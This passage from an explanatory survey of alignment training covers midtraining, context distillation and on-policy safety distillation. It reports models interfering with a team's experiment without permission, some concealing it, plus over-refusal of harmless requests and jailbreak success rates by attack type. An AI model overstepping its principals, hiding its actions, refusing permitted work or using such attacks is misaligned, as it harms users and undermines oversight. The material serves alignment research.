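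The researchers also compared three versions of the spec. One contained five rules, another added the values behind each rule, and a third instead added enough detailed subrules to match the second's length. Both additions reduced misalignment. In Qwen2.5, the rate at which models reinterpreted their safety rules to justify harm fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules. In Qwen3, it fell from 6% to zero with explanations and to 2% with subrules. Explanations helped more on this measure, but subrules helped too, so the results do not show that giving reasons is the only way to improve generalization.

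A principle's wording also poorly predicts what a model will learn from it. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on one value at a time and measured the effects on other values. The similarity between two values' descriptions correlated at only 0.05 with how training on one affected the other, while the best measures based on the model's activations correlated at 0.45.

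### When examples contradict the documents

Outside researchers have only partly reproduced the cheese result. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated it with six models. They wanted to know whether the documents change what a model learns from fine-tuning, or whether reading about affordability simply makes it favor affordable things. If $T_{d,f}$ is the strength of a value, with $d=1$ when the model read the documents and $f=1$ when it trained on the cheese conversations, the combined effect is

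$$T_{1,1}-T_{0,1}-T_{1,0}+T_{0,0}.$$

A positive result means the two stages together do more than the sum of their separate effects. The result was clearly positive for six of the twelve combinations of model and value, marginal for one and indistinguishable from zero for five. Llama, the model in the original experiment, showed the effect for pro-American values but not for affordability. The results on agentic misalignment replicated better, with rates close to those Li and colleagues had reported.

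Baines and colleagues then tested how easily fine-tuning examples could override the documents. They built a fictional task in which a model assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a charter of rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter also meant choosing the cheapest crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favored the cheapest crew reduced this to 13%.

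Those 164 are separating examples that point to the wrong rule. The documents strongly influenced the model's choice when fine-tuning left that choice open, but a few examples that settled it had more influence than all the documents together. In conversation, both versions of the model still described and endorsed the charter at similar rates, so asking the model about its principles would not have revealed the change.

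Documents were also a weak substitute for missing demonstrations. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on demonstrations of only five of the charter's seven clauses. Both the largest model and a smaller one fully learned those five even without the documents. For the other two clauses, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in the smaller one. The gain was smaller when the documents described the two clauses without showing a model following them.

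The effects may also fade during later training. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI researchers trained copies of a model on about 340 million tokens of stories and articles in which AIs behave either well or badly. After reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, the copies' average scores on agentic alignment tests were about the same. But Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of their documents persisted through reinforcement learning. The two results are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues used environments that rewarded harmless behavior, whereas OpenAI deliberately left out safety training.

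Even models trained with Anthropic's newer methods can do well on the original honeypots and still fail elsewhere. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new scenarios in which current models misbehave. In one, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment that its team has decided to run. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered without permission in 13 of 20 runs, though it always told the team. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 and concealed it in 11. Because the search targeted failures, these rates don't estimate how often the models would behave this way in ordinary use.

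## Training on the student's own answers: what on-policy distillation fixes and what it leaves

In Llama 2's safety distillation and Anthropic's ethics training, a prompted teacher wrote complete answers and the student learned to reproduce them. If the trained student makes a mistake early in its own answer, it has to continue from text unlike anything in the teacher's answers, and the error can grow. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use *exposure bias*. On-policy distillation reduces it by training the student on its own answers. Ye and colleagues applied the method to context distillation in February 2026.

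### The student writes and the teacher scores

One training step works as follows:

1. The student receives a batch of questions without the prompt and writes an answer to each.
2. The teacher receives the prompt, the question and the student's answer, and computes next-token probabilities at every position in that answer.
3. The loss compares the two models' probabilities at each position and averages over the answer.
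4. An update moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's, and the changed student writes the next batch.

In symbols, with $y_{<t}$ for the part of the answer before token $t$, the loss is

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

Ye and colleagues save computation by comparing the student and teacher only on the student's 256 most probable tokens. They normally freeze the teacher's weights. A small Qwen model scored 56.8% on medical questions with a frozen teacher and 50.0% when the teacher changed along with the student.

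The formula's expectation over answers $y$ uses the student's own samples, so training covers the partial answers the student is likely to produce, including its mistakes, and the teacher's scores show how to continue from them. The questions $x$ still come from $D$, which the developer chose in advance.

In the shop example, suppose that every training message containing "refund" is a complaint. A student that relies on that word writes suitably formal replies to all of them, so the teacher's scores don't correct the shortcut. $D$ contains no message thanking the shop for a quick refund, so the student never writes the misplaced apology that the teacher would have scored badly. Similarly, in the experiment with numbered tasks, letting the student write its own answers would not have put the sentiment number in front of a news article.

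### Forward and reverse KL

Askell and colleagues minimized the divergence with the teacher's probabilities first, known as *forward KL*. Ye and colleagues put the student's first, which gives *reverse KL*. Forward KL weights each disagreement by the teacher's probability and reverse KL by the student's. Suppose the prompted shop model usually responds to a vague complaint by apologizing or by asking what happened, and two imperfect students imitate it:

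| | Apologize | Ask what happened | Promise a refund | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | – | – |
| Broad student | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Narrow student | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL favors the broad student, which keeps both of the teacher's usual responses but promises a refund 30% of the time. Reverse KL favors the narrow student, which almost never asks questions but rarely does anything the teacher wouldn't. The direction of the KL matters only while the student doesn't match the teacher exactly.

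A student that relies on a keyword falls short in this way. Take the earlier case of 500 harmful and 100 harmless requests containing "bomb", and let the teacher be 99% certain each time, since reverse KL becomes infinite if the teacher is completely certain. Under forward KL, the best keyword student refuses about 83% of these requests. Under reverse KL, its refusal probability $q$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q}=\tfrac{5}{6}\log 99-\tfrac{1}{6}\log 99\approx 3.06,$$

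so it refuses about 96%. The loss that remains is also higher, at 0.73 nats instead of 0.41. Reverse KL therefore penalizes the keyword rule more, but a student that keeps the rule applies it more consistently and refuses more harmless requests.

Ye and colleagues compared their method with ordinary distillation, which used teacher-written answers and forward KL, so the comparison changed both who wrote the answers and the direction of the KL divergence. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, varied the two separately, using larger models trained for each task as teachers, without special prompts. The best average accuracy was 72% with student-written answers and 73% with teacher-written ones. Accuracy with forward KL was 71–73% in every combination, while accuracy with reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72% and depended heavily on the learning rate.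 Some of the differences that researchers credit to on-policy training may therefore come from the choice of divergence or learning rate.

### Students that score higher than their prompted teachers

Ye and colleagues distilled two system prompts that an automatic method had optimized. The medical prompt asks for evidence-based reasoning on multiple-choice questions. The safety prompt is for deciding whether a post is offensive or hateful. It asks the model to consider facts, opinion, sarcasm and tone, and to give a yes or no in a fixed format. Teacher and student were the same size. These are the percentages of correct answers on 500 held-out questions per task:

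| Task and model | Without prompt | With prompt | Ordinary distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Safety, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Safety, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

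On-policy distillation did better than ordinary distillation in five of the six comparisons. Every student also did better than the prompted model it imitated. A student that learned only the prompt's effect should score about the same as its teacher, so these students either also learned something else or benefited from how they were evaluated.

The way accuracy was measured explains part of the student's advantage over its prompted teacher. Ye and colleagues saved a version of the student every two steps and reported the average test accuracy of the best three, with no such selection for the prompted model. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same Llama prompts, but trained for 100 steps instead of 50 and averaged the last three saved versions. Their small Llama model scored 73.8% on safety, just below its prompted teacher's 74.1%. Across the eight combinations of model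 and task they tested, the student beat its teacher only once, with the same small model on medical questions.

Selection is unlikely to account for the small Llama student's whole 13.6-point lead on safety, because the sampling error with 500 questions is only about two points. Formatting may have contributed. Random guessing would get about half of yes-or-no questions right, so the original model, which scored 30.7%, probably gave many answers with no readable yes or no. In the repeat experiment, the same model scored 60.8% without the prompt. If the prompted teacher used the required format in most answers but not all, a student could learn to use it nearly every time, which would raise its score without improving its judgment of the posts.

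The student may also benefit from practice on the training questions. Ye and colleagues offer this explanation for a similar result in mathematics and text games, where the prompt contained lessons a model had drawn from its own earlier attempts. The student trains on questions the original model never saw, without being given the correct answers. It can learn how these questions are usually worded and which answers are common. If the teacher makes scattered mistakes on similar questions, a student that learns the general pattern may also avoid some of them.

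Such a pattern could be a shortcut. The training and test posts come from the same three datasets, so a rule based on their typical vocabulary would raise accuracy on both. A student that outperforms its teacher on this test could still do worse on posts from other datasets.

One way to isolate the prompt's contribution would be to distill an irrelevant prompt of similar length and format. Leaving the prompt out would not work here because, as Zhang and colleagues note, a teacher with the same weights, input and settings as the student gives the same probabilities, so the loss starts at zero. Their mathematics experiments without a solution in the prompt avoided this problem by using thinking mode only for the teacher.

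### Retained skills are a different test

Ye and colleagues also tested their students outside the trained domain. After on-policy distillation on mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 81.7% on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions, compared with 81.3% before training and 81.2% after ordinary distillation. A smaller model trained on a navigation game scored 67.1%, compared with 67.3% before and 65.1% after ordinary distillation. A student that had absorbed the safety prompt kept its accuracy on medical questions, scoring about four points higher than after ordinary distillation.

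These tests measure whether training damaged other skills. A prompt about hateful posts isn't supposed to change medical answers, so the ideal result is no change, and a student that judges posts by keywords could achieve that. Finding out what rule the student learned would require comparing its answers with the prompted teacher's on unfamiliar kinds of posts that still call for the safety prompt, which the paper doesn't do.

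Even the evidence on retained skills is mixed. Wang and colleagues found the opposite when they trained a Llama model on medical questions and tested it on harmful posts. The learning rate may explain some of the disagreement. In Piskorz and colleagues' experiments, average performance on unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower of two learning rates and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher one. Who wrote the answers mattered much less. Wang and colleagues used the highest rate in the range that Ye and colleagues had searched, and trained for twice as many steps.

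On-policy training had one consistent advantage in the controlled study. Students trained on their own answers with either divergence did better on harder versions of an arithmetic game. The advantage did not reliably persist after reinforcement learning.

An older study, *Efficient LLM Context Distillation* (Upadhayaya, Osti and colleagues, 2024), appears to show that even ordinary context distillation performs about as well on new inputs as on familiar ones. It used OPT language models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The teacher's prompt contained solved examples, and the student trained on 32 questions without those examples. The tasks were to judge whether one sentence follows from another and whether two sentences are paraphrases. With 16 examples in the prompt, the students averaged 52.0% on familiar datasets and 51.6% on unfamiliar ones.

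Accuracy hardly dropped, but it was already close to the 50% that guessing gives on a balanced yes-or-no task. One of the unfamiliar datasets consisted of sentence pairs with overlapping words, the cue that misled BERT in the example of the judge and the lawyer. If that dataset was balanced, a student that always answered "yes" when the words overlapped would also score about 50%. The result could therefore reflect a shortcut, guessing or very weak learning of the task.

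Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence in *Every Coin Has Two Sides* that narrow questions need not lead to narrow learning. They used on-policy distillation with teachers that had received extra training in reasoning. When teacher and student came from the same base model, training on mathematics problems alone also brought the student close to the teacher's level in programming. Problems that the teacher never solved were as useful as those it always solved. When teacher and student came from different base models, the student improved mainly on the kind of problem in its training set.

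Prompted teachers and their students usually share a base model, so this result is encouraging for context distillation. However, a student can apply a habit such as careful reasoning everywhere, because it is useful on almost every problem. To refuse only harmful requests, the student must learn when to refuse, and broad transfer doesn't ensure that it learns the right condition. Broad transfer can also spread a teacher's weaknesses. One mathematics teacher was worse at science than its student, and distillation lowered the student's science score even when all the training problems were in mathematics.

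### A safety prompt and its flip rate

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, applied on-policy distillation to refusals. The "safety tax" is the reasoning ability that models often lose in safety training. In their method, called OPSA, the teacher is a frozen copy of the student and receives one of two instructions along with the request, while the student sees only the request. If the dataset labels the request harmful, the instruction allows only a refusal. If the label is benign, the instruction calls the request safe and forbids refusing.

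The teacher therefore doesn't have to judge harm, so it is less likely to pass on false refusals like those Meta's preprompts seem to have caused. But the hidden label can create an information gap, as Llama 2's category labels could.

The instruction has to change the teacher's behavior, or the student has nothing to learn from it. Fu and colleagues measure this before training with the *teacher flip rate*. For an instruction $c$ and a set $Q_h$ of harmful requests, it is

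$$\mathrm{TFR}(c)=\frac{1}{|Q_h|}\sum_{x\in Q_h}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x)\text{ is unsafe and }f(c,x)\text{ is safe}\big],$$

where $f$ is the frozen model's most probable answer. They had GPT-5.5 write 30 candidate instructions and trained three small models with three of them. The flip rates ranged from 9% to 77.5%. In each model, a higher flip rate led to fewer harmful answers after training, although three instructions per model is a small sample.

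The flip rate does not measure how models respond to harmless requests. In Fu and colleagues' detailed results, false refusals rose between the weakest and the strongest instruction in all three models, although they write that false refusals did not rise with the flip rate. On WildBenign, a set of harmless requests taken from a jailbreak dataset, average refusals went from 0.3% to 23.5%, from 0% to 19.0% and from 4.1% to 16.5%. The rates behind these averages varied widely between training mixes.

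The main experiment used about 40,000 requests and the strongest instruction. Fu and colleagues compared OPSA with ThinkSafe, the earlier recipe, which trains a model on finished refusals it wrote under an instruction. Each cell gives the percentage before safety training, after ThinkSafe and after OPSA.

| Model | Harmful answers | WildBenign refusals | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9 / 19.0 / 15.4 | 0.2 / 24.4 / 7.6 | 51.7 / 44.3 / 48.0 |
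| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2 / 13.8 / 3.9 | 0 / 7.6 / 20.8 | 71.4 / 67.8 / 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 / 1.1 / 1.9 | 0.5 / 14.9 / 11.3 | 84.0 / 83.3 / 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3 / 42.0 / 32.3 | 0.5 / 27.0 / 8.7 | 61.2 / 57.6 / 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8 / 10.0 / 8.8 | 0.5 / 14.6 / 8.1 | 73.0 / 71.1 / 71.8 |

OPSA nearly eliminated the average loss of reasoning ability. The average score was 68.3 before training, 64.8 after ThinkSafe and 67.9 after OPSA. OPSA also caused fewer false refusals than ThinkSafe on WildBenign in four of the five models. However, all five still refused far more of these requests than before training, and Qwen3-1.7B went from refusing none to refusing a fifth. On XSTest, OPSA's average false refusal rate was slightly higher than ThinkSafe's, though both were low.

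These new refusals probably arose in the student, because the teacher was instructed during training to answer every harmless request. Fu and colleagues do not report how often the teacher refuses WildBenign requests when given that instruction, and that figure would settle the question. If the teacher answers nearly all of them, the student must have learned an inaccurate boundary between harmful and harmless requests.

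The jailbreak results show most clearly what on-policy training covers. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded against each model, with ThinkSafe first and OPSA second.

| Attack | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compliant opening | 5.7 → 2.3 | 3.8 → 0 | 0.2 → 0 | 14.3 → 3.6 | 8.2 → 0.4 |
| Jailbreak templates written by people | 12.8 → 9.9 | 21.5 → 12.6 | 1.4 → 0.7 | 26.1 → 31.5 | 10.8 → 20.9 |
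| Persuasive rewording | 5.0 → 6.1 | 6.6 → 2.3 | 1.5 → 1.0 | 9.6 → 9.6 | 7.5 → 7.3 |
| Repeated rewording with feedback | 25.8 → 33.8 | 22.0 → 17.2 | 8.6 → 12.8 | 34.8 → 25.8 | 18.0 → 20.5 |

The attack in the top row leaves the request unchanged and makes the model's output begin with words of compliance. OPSA reduced this attack's success in every model. An untrained student often begins to comply, so on-policy training includes many such openings, which the teacher scores under an instruction to refuse. The other attacks change the request, and the results against them are mixed, even though the training set included some adversarially worded requests. We would expect this pattern if training widens the range of partial answers but not the range of questions.

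The comparison with ThinkSafe does not isolate the effect of on-policy training because, unlike ThinkSafe, OPSA also used the teacher's full probabilities and gave the teacher an instruction for harmless requests. The choice of divergence also affected the results. For the smallest model, using forward KL alone instead of OPSA's usual average of forward and reverse KL lowered harmful answers from 15.4% to 11.8% but raised average false refusals from 6.4% to 10.3%.

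### "Based on the text" with no text

Like the students that cited an unseen "reference solution", the student in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) copied remarks about a hidden prompt. The teacher received an example answer to each question and sometimes a passage of text. The student received only the question, but sometimes began its answer with "Based on the text..." or a similar phrase.

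Having the student write the answers doesn't prevent it from learning to start them with "Based". At the first token there is no partial answer, so the teacher's high probability for "Based" pushes the student toward it no matter how the answer continues.

Shenfeld and colleagues suppressed the phrases by leaving the first few tokens out of the loss, which did not reduce accuracy. They call this a heuristic fix and consider a principled solution an open problem. Leaving out the first tokens would be a poor choice for safety training. Fu and colleagues found that the teacher and the untrained student disagreed most within the first ten tokens of an answer, where the model either refuses or begins to comply. Ignoring those tokens would discard much of what the student is supposed to learn.

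The habit does not always grow with training. On a customer service benchmark, Penaloza and colleagues found that their student agents' output did not leak the teacher's hidden information more often as training continued. This may be because a penalty keeps their teacher close to the student.

Shenfeld and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer than the others to measuring whether a prompt's content carries over to new questions. The teacher's prompts contained articles about natural disasters of 2025, which the model had not encountered in pretraining. The student answered indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, with 98% accuracy, compared with 80% for a model fine-tuned on question-and-answer pairs from the same articles. The test did not include ordinary distillation from the same teacher, so the result does not isolate the effect of on-policy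 training. They made that comparison in a separate test on tool use, and the on-policy student did better.

*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) found that facts are much harder to transfer than procedures. In its synthetic tasks, students that had to learn a procedure reached over 95% accuracy on their training questions. When the answers depended on facts that only the teacher had, accuracy stayed at or below about 30%, and the divergence leveled off above zero. The disaster articles covered only nine events, and the student went through the questions several times, so it may have had a better chance to memorize them.

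The method also requires a teacher that makes good use of its prompt. On chemistry questions, Shenfeld and colleagues' student did worse than an ordinarily fine-tuned model at 3 billion parameters, but four points better at 7 billion and seven points better at 14 billion. They attribute the trend to larger models' greater ability to learn from examples in a prompt. Training took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning because the student had to generate a new answer to every question.
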